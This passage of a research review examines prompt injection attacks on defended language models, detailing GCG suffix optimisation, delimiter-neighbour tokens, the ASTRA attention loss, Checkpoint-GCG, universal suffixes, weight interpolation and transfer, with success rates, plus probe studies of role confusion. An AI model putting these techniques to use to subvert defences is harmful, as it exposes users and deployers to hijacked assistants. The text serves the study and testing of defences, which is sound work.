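Data stealing was harder because it requires two actions, and the attack optimised its string only for the first.

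Zhan and colleagues also tried strings developed against one defence on the others. They name sandwiching, but not tags, as a defence where a string developed specifically against it worked much better than the other strings. This fits the finding by Nasr and colleagues that attackers needed no special technique for tags.

GCG may be less effective on longer agent tasks. In a small test on AgentDojo, using an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a warning in the prompt, GCG succeeded in 7 of 16 cases, compared with 1 for the ordinary injection. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the string was harder to optimise because the AgentDojo prompts were longer, averaging 3,823 tokens compared with 1,033 for InjecAgent. They didn't test tags or sandwiching on AgentDojo.

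### Replacing the reserved tokens with their neighbours

An attacker who knows how StruQ and SecAlign work can attack their delimiters. Both defences mark the sections of a prompt with reserved tokens and delete those tokens from the data. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for ordinary tokens that would not be deleted but would still resemble the reserved ones to the model.

They measured resemblance by the distance between embeddings. For a reserved token with embedding a and an ordinary token with embedding b, the distance is

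d = √[ (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … ]

with one term for each number in the embedding. For every reserved token, they took the ordinary token with the smallest distance and used it as a delimiter. They could then lay out the injected prompt like a genuine one. The model works with embeddings rather than spelling, so it might treat a neighbour somewhat like the real delimiter.

Jia and colleagues tried this with two kinds of connecting text: a handwritten one that combined the usual tricks, such as a fake answer, and one generated with GCG. They downloaded the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and tested them on OpenPromptInjection and on MMLU-PI, a new test set made from multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the attack success value, from 0 to 1, first for the standard attack and then for the version with neighbouring tokens.

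| Attack | Defence | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GCG | StruQ | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| GCG | SecAlign | 0.24 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.88 |
| Handwritten | None | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| Handwritten | StruQ | 0.03 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.16 |
| Handwritten | SecAlign | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.13 |

With GCG, the neighbouring tokens raised the score in all four tests of a defended model. When Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of the defences trained from the base model, Llama3-8B, SecAlign's scores rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and from 0.68 to 0.88. StruQ's rose from 0.96 to 1.00 on one test set and stayed at 0.92 on the other.

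The handwritten attack did not gain consistently. Jia and colleagues suggest that the extra delimiters roughly doubled its length, making the prompt harder for the model to process. This could explain why the score fell on the undefended model, but not why StruQ's score rose on both test sets. Chance is unlikely to explain that rise, because the sets contain 4,900 and 1,000 attack cases. On the versions trained from Llama3-8B, the handwritten scores rose in all four tests, including on the undefended version, so the resemblance to reserved tokens can't be the whole reason.

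These results are compatible with StruQ's own test, in which near-copies of the delimiters succeeded at most 1% of the time. That test mostly varied the spelling of the old text delimiters, whose embeddings differ greatly from those of the reserved tokens, whereas Jia and colleagues looked for tokens with embeddings close to the reserved ones.

The results without optimisation are also fairly similar. Even with neighbouring tokens, the handwritten attack scored only 0.09 and 0.16 against StruQ. The closest ordinary token may still be too far from the reserved one for the model to treat the two alike very often. The high scores came from GCG, and the neighbouring tokens made its search more effective.

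### Why ordinary GCG did so much better than before

On the same base model, the SecAlign paper reported GCG success rates of 4% against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. Before adapting the attack, Jia and colleagues got scores of 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection, and 0.88 and 0.72 on MMLU-PI. The neighbouring tokens then added between 0.12 and 0.22, so most of the difference between the two papers comes from something other than the adaptation.

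Jia and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier tests to the range of tasks, since those tests relied mainly on "Print exactly Hacked!". They are probably right, but the length and plausibility of the target may matter as much as the variety. In MMLU-PI, the target is one of a few possible answers to an exam question, which a model might give anyway, so GCG's task is much easier than forcing the word "Hacked" into an unrelated response. OpenPromptInjection includes longer targets, such as summaries and corrected sentences, and SecAlign resisted GCG better there.

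GCG can also force an answer without getting the model to do the injected task. The undefended model answers only 45% of MMLU-PI questions correctly, yet GCG scored 1.00 against it. GCG optimises for the answer that the test set marks as correct, so it can produce correct answers that the model wouldn't have reached by attempting the question. This is still a serious failure, because an attacker who wants a CV-screening tool to answer "yes" needs only that output. But a score of 1.00 on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that an attacker could make an agent carry out a long series of actions as reliably.

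Handwritten attacks score 0.10 to 0.16 against the defended models on MMLU-PI. This is not good evidence that the attacks work, because a model can give the attacker's answer by chance. The StruQ version gets only 35% of the questions right, and the test pairs questions that have different correct answers. If there are four options, a wrong answer to the user's question will match the attacker's answer about one time in three. This could produce a score of around 0.2 even if the model ignored every injection.

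### GPT-4o mini

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, the model in which OpenAI deployed the instruction hierarchy. They didn't have its weights, so they used only the standard handwritten attack. The attack scored 0.68 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.75 on MMLU-PI.

When a user asked for the same kinds of task directly, the model scored 0.71 and 0.73. It therefore performed the attacker's task about as well as it would have for a user, which suggests that it followed nearly every injection. The instruction hierarchy offered almost no protection in this test, even though the attacker used neither gradients nor repeated attempts.

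The SecAlign team measured a 1% success rate on the same model, but they used a fixed word as the attack's target response and put the injected data in a tool's output. Either choice might explain the gap. If the placement matters, the hierarchy may give little protection to an application that pastes a web page into the user's message.

### The cost to ordinary performance

The StruQ and SecAlign papers reported little or no loss of quality, because the defended and undefended models beat an older OpenAI model about equally often. Jia and colleagues object that high win rates against a weak opponent don't show that either version is good. They compared each defended model directly with its undefended version, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. They also scored the models on tasks with known answers.

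| Model | Win rate against undefended version | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| with StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| with SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Llama3-8B, ordinary instruction tuning | – | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| with StruQ | 48.0% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| with SecAlign | 55.0% | 0.54 | 0.37 |

SecAlign cut Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on OpenPromptInjection by about a quarter. Jia and colleagues conclude that both defences harm general performance, contrary to the original claims.

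The results for Llama3-8B suggest that the defensive part of the training isn't the main cause. The undefended version of that model had also been instruction-tuned, but only on clean examples, and the defences lowered its scores by just 0.03 to 0.05, or 6 to 10 of the 200 questions in MMLU-PI. Meta had already tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct before StruQ and SecAlign trained it again on an older model's answers. That second round of training probably caused most of the loss, and Meta SecAlign later avoided the problem by using the model's own answers. A developer who installs the released StruQ or SecAlign version of Llama3-8B-Instruct still gets a worse model.

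### Small samples, known prompts and small models

GCG is slow, so Jia and colleagues optimised only 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from MMLU-PI. If the scores are read as success rates, the increase from 0.72 to 0.88 against SecAlign on MMLU-PI means 22 successful cases instead of 18, a difference that luck in the random sampling could explain. The increase from 0.24 to 0.46 on OpenPromptInjection, or from 12 cases to 23, is harder to attribute to luck. GCG's scores rose in seven of the eight tests on defended models and fell in none, so the neighbouring tokens probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence that ordinary GCG breaks StruQ is much stronger, because the attack scored at least 0.80 in all four tests.

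The attacker also knew the full prompt in each case, including the user's instruction. Kerckhoffs's principle justifies assuming the attacker knows the defence, but a user's request isn't part of the defence. Assuming the attacker knows the request is reasonable for an application that sends the same instruction every time, such as one that screens CVs, but less so for a general assistant. Liu and colleagues showed with universal injections that an attacker can sometimes do without this knowledge, but they tested tags and sandwiching, not StruQ or SecAlign.

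An attacker without the target model's weights would have to develop a string on another model, and that string would then have to work on the target. Zou and colleagues developed jailbreak strings on small open models and tried several on each request, counting a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Running the search for longer sometimes made the strings transfer less well, because they overfit the models used to develop them.

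The three injection studies used GCG only on models with at most 8 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded less often on larger models. The tests used harmful requests and coding prompts on models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters, but these came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the result. With Meta SecAlign, GCG succeeded more than twice as often on the larger version as on the smaller one, so a developer can't count on a larger model to resist GCG.

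SecAlign's better scores require similar caution because GCG often stalls on SecAlign before it finds a working string. A white-box attack designed to avoid stalling could find strings that GCG misses.

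## White-box tests that use attention or training history

### Why a failed GCG run is weak evidence

GCG uses gradients to shortlist the token substitutions it tests. In *May I have your Attention?*, Nishit Pandya and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, checked how much this helps. They injected the usual "Print exactly Hacked!" into 50 AlpacaFarm tasks and added 20 tokens to optimise. On each task, they ran GCG and a version that shortlisted substitutions at random. Both started from the same random string and ran for 500 steps, calculating the exact loss of 512 candidates at each step before choosing the best.

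The gradients made almost no difference. GCG's lowest loss averaged 0.7 higher than the random version's with one run per task, and 0.2 lower with five. The loss is a logarithm, so a loss 0.2 lower means that GCG made the target about 1.2 times as likely as the random version did. Luck mattered much more than the gradients, since the difference between the two versions in single runs had a standard deviation of 8.4, equivalent to a factor of more than 4,000 in the target's probability. Either version was about equally likely to be ahead in a single run.

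Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit from gradients. The result is also compatible with GCG's large lead over AutoPrompt in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Both methods use gradients, but GCG also considers every position in the string at each step, as did the random version in the San Diego test. Pandya and colleagues suspect that the loss changes too erratically from one token to another for gradients to be useful.

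If they are right, a GCG run amounts to about 256,000 guesses along a path from one starting string, a tiny fraction of the possible strings. When a run fails, the tester learns that one path didn't reach a working string, but learns very little about whether such strings exist.

The first GCG tests of StruQ and SecAlign on instruction-tuned models also had a technical fault. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original code calculated GCG's loss with one prompt template and evaluated the finished string with another. GCG therefore optimised the string for a slightly different prompt from the one in the test, which probably made the defences look stronger than they were. The table compares the rates in the SecAlign paper with those from Yang's team at Imperial College London and from the San Diego team. All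 three used 20 tokens and up to 500 steps.

| Defended model | SecAlign paper | Imperial College | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, StruQ | 4% | 26% or 42% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, StruQ | 15% | 88% | 70% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign | 0% | 6% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SecAlign | 1% | 18% | 32.5% |

The two later columns differ partly because each team drew its own sample of 40 or 50 tasks, and the Imperial College team trained its own copies of the defended models. Its paper also gives two different figures for StruQ on Llama. Every later figure is still higher than the original one. The mismatched templates may also explain some of the gap that Jia and colleagues attributed to their wider range of tasks.

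Developers still report ordinary GCG results. *SecPO* (2026) proposes a replacement for DPO in this kind of training, and reports that the replacement reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.7% to 5.8%. A three-point improvement is hard to interpret when different teams' results for the same defence and base model range from 4% to 57.5%. *SecPO* excludes white-box attackers from its threat model and reports the GCG result only as an additional test.

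### The attention loss

Pandya and colleagues' ASTRA attack uses a different loss to find a better starting string for GCG. A model would follow the injected instruction if its context window contained nothing else, so ASTRA searches for a string that makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt.

Language models have components called attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes when the model predicts the next one. Each head gives every token in the context a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a user asks the model to "Summarise this page", and the page contains the instruction "Print Hacked" followed by the attacker's string. One head's weights might look like this before and after the attack:

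| | Summarise | this | page | Print | Hacked | Attacker's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The attention loss for one head is

head loss = 1 − (sum of the weights on the injected instruction)

In the example, the loss falls from 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 to 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. It would reach zero if the head attended only to "Print Hacked". Attention to the attacker's string doesn't reduce the loss, because the string is gibberish with no instruction to follow. AttnGCG, an earlier jailbreak method, did reward attention to the gibberish, and it used only the attention in the model's last layer. Pandya and colleagues note that it improved on GCG only slightly.

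A typical model has more than a thousand heads, and many have little effect on whether it outputs "Hacked". ASTRA gives each head a weight, w, and adds up the results:

attention loss = w₁ × (loss of head 1) + w₂ × (loss of head 2) + …

Researchers often find out which heads matter by switching them off one at a time, but this is slow with so many. ASTRA instead uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each head:

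sensitivity = |∂ log p(target) / ∂a₁| + |∂ log p(target) / ∂a₂| + …

a₁, a₂ and so on are the head's attention weights on the successive tokens of the prompt. Each term measures how fast the log-probability of the target changes with that weight. If two heads both have a head loss of 0.70 but their sensitivities are 5 and 0.1, the first contributes 3.5 to the total and the second 0.07, so the search will concentrate on the first.

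Pandya and colleagues adjusted these sensitivities for length and averaged them over examples from Dolly, an open instruction dataset. They then set the weights of the least sensitive 75% of heads to zero, since those heads would mostly add noise.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it measures how much a head affects the target but not in which direction. A head can therefore get a high weight even if attending to the injected instruction would make the target less likely. This seems to be good enough in practice. On the SecAlign models, the chosen weights led to lower final losses than four alternatives, including weighting all heads equally and using only the first or last layer.

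### The two phases and the effect of more tokens

ASTRA first runs GCG's search method with the attention loss in place of the usual loss. It then runs ordinary GCG, starting from the first-phase string that gave the target the highest probability. In a run of 500 steps, the first phase took 350 and the second 150. ASTRA used the same total number of steps and candidates as GCG but took about twice as long because it had to compute and store the attention weights.

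The first phase only finds a promising starting point. The second is necessary because a model can attend to an instruction without obeying it. Pandya and colleagues didn't repeat their random-candidate test with the attention loss, so it's unclear whether ASTRA succeeds because its gradients are more informative or because the loss is a better measure of progress.

They tested ASTRA and GCG on SecAlign with strings of different lengths. Each rate comes from the same 40 AlpacaFarm tasks.

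| Tokens before + after the instruction | Llama3-8B, GCG | Llama3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA broke more tasks than GCG at every string length, but its lead varied. With 20 tokens on Llama, ASTRA broke eight tasks and GCG broke five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 tokens on Mistral, ASTRA broke 30 and GCG broke 13. The gap on Mistral narrowed as the string grew, and with 35 tokens ASTRA broke 33 and GCG broke 28.

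Adding five tokens also raised ordinary GCG's success rate on Llama from 12.5% to 32.5%, a larger gain than switching to ASTRA gave at the original length. All the extra tokens went in front of the injected instruction, where there had been none before, so their position may matter as much as their number. The standard test, which puts 20 tokens at the end, had understated how effective GCG could be.

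The limit of 20 tokens was somewhat arbitrary. In attacks on image classifiers, researchers restrict how much the attacker may change a picture because a person might notice a large change. No comparable limit applies to text on a web page or in a long email, and models' context windows keep growing. Pandya and colleagues recommend testing a defence at several lengths, with random starting strings, and measuring how fast the attack success rate rises. SecAlign does badly by this standard on Llama, where 15 additional tokens raised ASTRA's success rate from 20% to 72.5%.

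StruQ was easier to break. With 20 tokens, GCG succeeded on 28 of the 40 tasks against Mistral and 23 against Llama. Pandya and colleagues ran ASTRA only on the tasks where GCG had failed, and it broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama, bringing the totals to 38 and 31. These counts don't measure ASTRA's advantage over GCG, because GCG's results depend heavily on luck and a second run from a new starting string would probably have broken some of the tasks that the first run missed.

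The sample originally had 50 tasks, but ASTRA couldn't run on ten of them because of hardware limits. Pandya and colleagues used a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which probably wasn't enough. Each head produces *n*² attention weights for a prompt of *n* tokens, so the missing tasks were probably the longest ones, and the success rates may not apply to long inputs. Agents would be even harder to attack this way. At the average length of the AgentDojo prompts that Zhan and colleagues attacked, each head would produce more than 14 million weights, or over 14 billion for a model with a thousand heads.

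ASTRA also needs a fixed target response, which an attacker can't write in advance if the goal is to make the model reveal a user's passport number. Pandya and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole prompt, including the user's request. They acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, but the StruQ and SecAlign teams assumed the same in their own GCG tests.

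### Attacking each stage of the defence's training

Checkpoint-GCG, the attack that Yang and colleagues introduced, also improves GCG's starting string, but it gets that string from the defence's training. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers can save a copy of the model, known as a checkpoint, after any of them. The first checkpoint is the undefended model and the last is the finished defence. Checkpoint-GCG attacks them in order:

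1. It runs GCG on the undefended model, which usually gives way quickly.
2. It uses the successful string as the starting string for the next checkpoint. The string may still work there, and if not, GCG adjusts it until it does.
3. It repeats this for each later checkpoint, ending with the finished defence.

GCG runs for up to 1,000 steps on each checkpoint. If the loss doesn't improve for 250 steps, the attack moves on to the next checkpoint, starting from the best string found so far.

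Yang and colleagues explain why this might work with an approximation. If *s* is the attacker's string, then after one training step

new log p(target | s) ≈ old log p(target | s) − η × (g · h)

where η is the size of the training step, g is the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and h is the gradient of the training loss. SecAlign's training penalises the attacker's answer, so g and h tend to point in similar directions and their product is positive. Each step then makes the target slightly less likely, and a few substitutions can restore it. An attacker who starts with the finished model faces the combined effect of hundreds of steps, and no single substitution may help much. The argument assumes that the best string changes gradually as the weights change. Yang and colleagues present it as an intuition, since a string of tokens can't change gradually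 in any strict sense.

The attack became less reliable when it used too few intermediate checkpoints. SecAlign's training of Llama3-8B-Instruct produced 898 checkpoints. In a small test, attacking all of them in turn succeeded on all 20 tasks, with an average of 4,228 GCG steps per task. Attacking only the 64 checkpoints where the weights were changing fastest also succeeded on every task, in about half as many steps. The success rate fell to 50% with 19 checkpoints and to 20% with five. As the gaps between checkpoints grew, GCG increasingly failed to adapt the string from one to the next.

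The main test used 50 AlpacaFarm tasks and about 100 checkpoints per defended model. The middle column shows results for ordinary GCG when given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on each task.

| Defended model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, StruQ | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, StruQ | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, StruQ | 48% | 52% | 90% |
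| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SecAlign | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, SecAlign | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Running ordinary GCG for more steps barely helped against SecAlign. On Llama, it could still fail after thousands of steps, while nearly half of Checkpoint-GCG's successes took fewer than 1,000 steps in total, or under 50 minutes at about three seconds per step on an A100 GPU.

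Yang and colleagues also tried several published improvements to GCG on the SecAlign version of Llama. Starting from random strings, or from the word "Hacked" repeated, left the success rate at 6%. Starting from a string that had already worked on another task raised it to 16%. Three changes to the search algorithm gave rates between 2% and 16%. One of these replaced several tokens at once, which should help when no single substitution does, but its success rate was still far below Checkpoint-GCG's 88%.

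The checkpoints also helped BEAST, a search without gradients that builds a string by testing possible tokens and keeping the most promising ones. On 20 tasks against the same SecAlign model, BEAST never succeeded when it attacked the finished model directly, but it succeeded on 80% when it worked through the checkpoints. This fits the San Diego result, because if gradients add little, a good starting string can determine whether an attack succeeds with or without them.

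These tests all used the "Hacked" injection, so Yang and colleagues tested 20 more cases from SEP, each with a different injected instruction and target response. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same number of steps. The sample is small, but it shows that the weakness isn't limited to that one injection.

Checkpoint-GCG doesn't use attention in its search, but its strings appear to affect attention much as ASTRA's do. Yang and colleagues gave the finished model each of the strings found at successive checkpoints and measured the model's attention. Later strings shifted it from the user's request to the injection. Most of this shift occurred across checkpoints from early in training, where the attack also used most of its steps. The team measured only heads they had selected because those heads shift this way during injections, so the result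 can't show that the shift causes the attack to succeed.

### One suffix for many prompts

Each string so far was made for one known prompt. Yang and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes by optimising a single 20-token string on ten AlpacaFarm tasks, adding the tasks one at a time at each checkpoint. They then tested it on the other 198 tasks.

On SecAlign's Llama model, the Checkpoint-GCG suffix succeeded on 75.3% of the unseen tasks, while ordinary GCG with the same number of steps produced a suffix that never worked. The suffixes for SecAlign's Mistral and Qwen models succeeded more often, at 89.9% and 78.3%. Against StruQ, ordinary GCG could also find universal suffixes if it had enough steps. On Llama, its suffix worked on 74.2% of the unseen tasks, compared with 88.9% for Checkpoint-GCG's.

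The Llama suffix was less reliable on SEP, which uses a different kind of prompt from AlpacaFarm, and succeeded on 40.0% of 500 items. The Mistral and Qwen suffixes did about as well on SEP as on AlpacaFarm.

An attacker with a universal suffix can put the same text where many people's assistants will read it. Yang and colleagues use the success@k formula to calculate the chance of success over *k* different prompts. The formula suits this situation better than repeated attempts on one case, because each attempt involves a new prompt. With a 75.3% success rate, the chance of fooling at least one of five assistants is 1 − 0.247^5, or 99.9%, if their users' prompts resemble those in the test.

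When Yang and colleagues increased the suffix length from 20 tokens to 25 and then 30, its success on unseen tasks fell from 75.3% to 64.1% and then 45.5%, though it still worked on all ten training tasks. They suspect that the longer strings fitted details of the training tasks. Extra tokens increased success in the ASTRA tests, where the attacker optimised and tested each string on the same prompt. Extra tokens therefore help most when the attacker knows the prompt, and a universal attack may need more training tasks to benefit from them.

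"Universal" can also have a broader meaning. Liang, Li and Yu (2024), at Tencent, used gradients to look for a trigger that would work in different contexts and for any output the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues optimised their suffix for one injected instruction, so an attacker with another goal might have to run the search again.

### Attackers without the checkpoints

Outside attackers don't normally have the intermediate checkpoints from a defence's training. A developer can release the finished weights, as Meta did with Meta SecAlign, and keep the checkpoints private or delete them. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't justify assuming that attackers have them. A 96% success rate with Checkpoint-GCG is therefore not an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed against SecAlign.

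Yang and colleagues intend Checkpoint-GCG mainly as a test for developers to run before they release a model. Developers already have the checkpoints, and a successful attack proves that some short string defeats the finished model. An attacker can use that string without the checkpoints, so the defence then depends on nobody finding it another way.

For open models, an attacker can make substitutes for the checkpoints. Anyone who has the weights of both the undefended and the defended model can calculate mixtures of the two:

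mixed weights = (1 − t) × undefended weights + t × defended weights

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixed model's weights move from those of the undefended model to those of the defended one. A weight of 0.40 in the undefended model and 0.50 in the defended one would be 0.45 halfway. Yang and colleagues made 51 such models between Llama3-8B-Instruct and its SecAlign version, then attacked them in order. The attack succeeded on 90% of 20 tasks and took an average of 1,205 steps, or about an hour on an A100. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 69.9% to 97.2%, so the method may be somewhat worse than using real checkpoints, but it is far better than ordinary GCG, which succeeded 6% to 12% of the time against the same defence.

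This largely answers the objection for SecAlign on Llama, since both sets of weights are public. Yang and colleagues tested the method only on that model. It should be possible to try it on any defence with a public base model, including Meta SecAlign, but it can't be used against a model that attackers can reach only over the internet.

An attacker without the target's weights can instead develop a suffix on a similar model. SecAlign's training code is public, so the attacker could train a defended model and save every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues took the universal suffix from SecAlign's Llama3-8B-Instruct and tried it unchanged on the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model, which uses the newer Llama 3.1 and an improved training recipe. The suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time, about three times GCG's rate in Meta's own test, which used the model's weights.

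An attacker with access to the target's weights could raise the suffix's success rate on unseen tasks to 78.3% with five more GCG steps on the ten training tasks. A suffix from ordinary GCG didn't work at all on the target, even after 5,000 more steps. Finding the first suffix was evidently much harder than adapting it to a new model, and once one person has found it, others don't have to repeat the search.

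The suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models, however, succeeded 0% of the time on Meta SecAlign. The successful transfer was between two versions of Llama with the same number of parameters and closely related defences, conditions about as favourable to transfer as possible. A company that trains its own base model and keeps the weights private would get some protection from this attack, but it would still be exposed to black-box searches like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, which don't need a similar model.

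A search method developed on one model family can work on another, even when the attack strings it finds don't transfer. *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents devise new white-box search algorithms by trying to force random outputs from three models outside the Llama 3 family. The experimenters then used the algorithms to find 20-token suffixes for the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model. The best algorithms succeeded every time, although they were not designed for prompt injection or for that defence. The strongest baseline, with automatically tuned settings, reached 82%, while GCG reached 47.1% in Meta's own test.

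## What measurements inside models say about why separators fail

A successful attack shows that a separator failed, but not why. The model may distinguish instructions from data only weakly, or it may identify the source of a text by its style or position rather than its tag. The injection may draw the model's attention away from the user's request, or the defence's training may have covered too few kinds of attack. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies.

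### Separation as a matter of degree

Zverev and colleagues define separation by moving a request from one part of the prompt to another. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and an unrelated request *x*, and run the model *g* twice, once with the request in the data and once with it in the instructions:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much the two sets of likely outputs differ, and the average covers many combinations of task, data and request. Separation would be zero for a model that joined its two inputs, because it would receive the same text both times. A model that never followed instructions in the data would usually behave very differently in the two cases, and real models fall somewhere between the two.

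A model has too many possible outputs for anyone to calculate exactly how well it separates instructions from data, so the SEP test set checks outputs for a telltale word, such as "murder" when the question asks what a group of crows is called. Suppose the word appears for 800 of 1,000 items when the question is in the instructions, and for 600 of those 800 when the question is in the data. The model kept instructions and data apart in the other 200 of the 800 items, so its score is 25%.

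Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, putting instructions in the system message and data in the user message. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. They then tried several remedies. The table gives averages for the seven open models.

| | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt template | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Requests answered when in the instructions | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

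Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem by this measure, but it made the models worse at following legitimate requests. Llama-2 answered 83.3% of them before fine-tuning and 16.5% afterwards. Meta SecAlign's later results suggest that much of this loss depends on how the model is trained. A prompt template raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8% to 95.3% without a similar loss, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the test set.

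More capable models did not score higher. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, and Gemma-7B lower than Gemma-2B. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models ignore the extra request because they struggle to do two tasks at once. Gemma-2B had the highest score but answered only 36.7% of the requests in its instructions. The problem has persisted in newer models such as GPT-5, which followed about half of SEP's injected questions.

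The score depends only on outputs, so it doesn't show why a model names the group of crows. The model may have mistaken the question for part of its instructions, or it may have recognised the question as data and answered anyway.

### Shortcuts based on task and position

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined what models learn from training to respect roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. The test prompts described assistants that had to refuse certain requests, such as for specific investment advice, and they added a sentence cancelling the restriction. The model should ignore this sentence in the user's message but give it weight in the system prompt, where it comes from the developer.

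The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The fine-tuned model would have looked almost perfectly secure on a standard test, which puts attacks only in the user's message. But it had become less sensitive to whether the sentence came from the user or the system prompt, and had probably learned to refuse whenever it saw that kind of sentence. The experiment used only 50 prompts, with ten responses to each, and the model was a reconstruction, not one OpenAI had deployed.

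Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model couldn't learn to recognise them. In each example, the user's message could be read as either an instruction or data. If the system prompt asked the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output was "Hypothetical".

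Resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%, but the model had learned to treat familiar kinds of task, such as grammar checking, as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its outputs stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected much of this problem, and resistance to a harder set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

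The retrained model relied on position instead. On a simple password-checking task, it resisted every attack when the task opened the system prompt, but fewer than half when the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task. To check that distance was responsible, they inserted blank tokens in place of those sentences, and in another test changed only the position numbers the model uses to track word order. Both changes gradually made the model stop treating the task as an instruction. Meta SecAlign's developers had found a similar position-based shortcut.

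Strengthening the delimiters did little to improve resistance to attacks. Without the swapped examples, also training the delimiters' embeddings changed resistance on the two hardest attack sets from 33% to 35% and from 33% to 32%. Leaving a gap of 512 position numbers between the system and user text, which changes the position of every user token, raised resistance from 33% to 62% on the first set and to 37% on the second. Marking every user token therefore helped more than strengthening the boundary marker, though it helped very little on the second set.

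### Role confusion

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role models internally assign to each piece of text. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate the probability of each role, such as user, tool or system, from the numbers a model computes for one token. In real conversations, user tags always surround text that sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the tag. To avoid this, they trained the probes on identical passages of ordinary web text placed inside each role's tags, so that only the tags distinguished the roles.

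They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations. The table gives the average probabilities for the users' messages, first in their correct tags and then in tool tags, as if the messages had come from a web page.

| Model | User tags: "user" | Tool tags: "user" | Tool tags: "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
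| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags moved the probabilities only slightly, even though the probes had learned only from tags. For system prompts, position mattered more than tags. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a prompt got a "system" probability of nearly 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt starting at token 100 got about 5%.

These probabilities also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts against an agent running gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues kept the injected command the same and changed only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates claimed the command came from the user, and others claimed it came from a tool. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest "user" probability and 70% in the group where it had the highest. The probability still predicted success after the researchers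 accounted for the role each template claimed.

In a separate jailbreak test, they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rewrote the same argument in ordinary prose. The rewriting also cut the probe's probability for "reasoning" from 79% to 29%.

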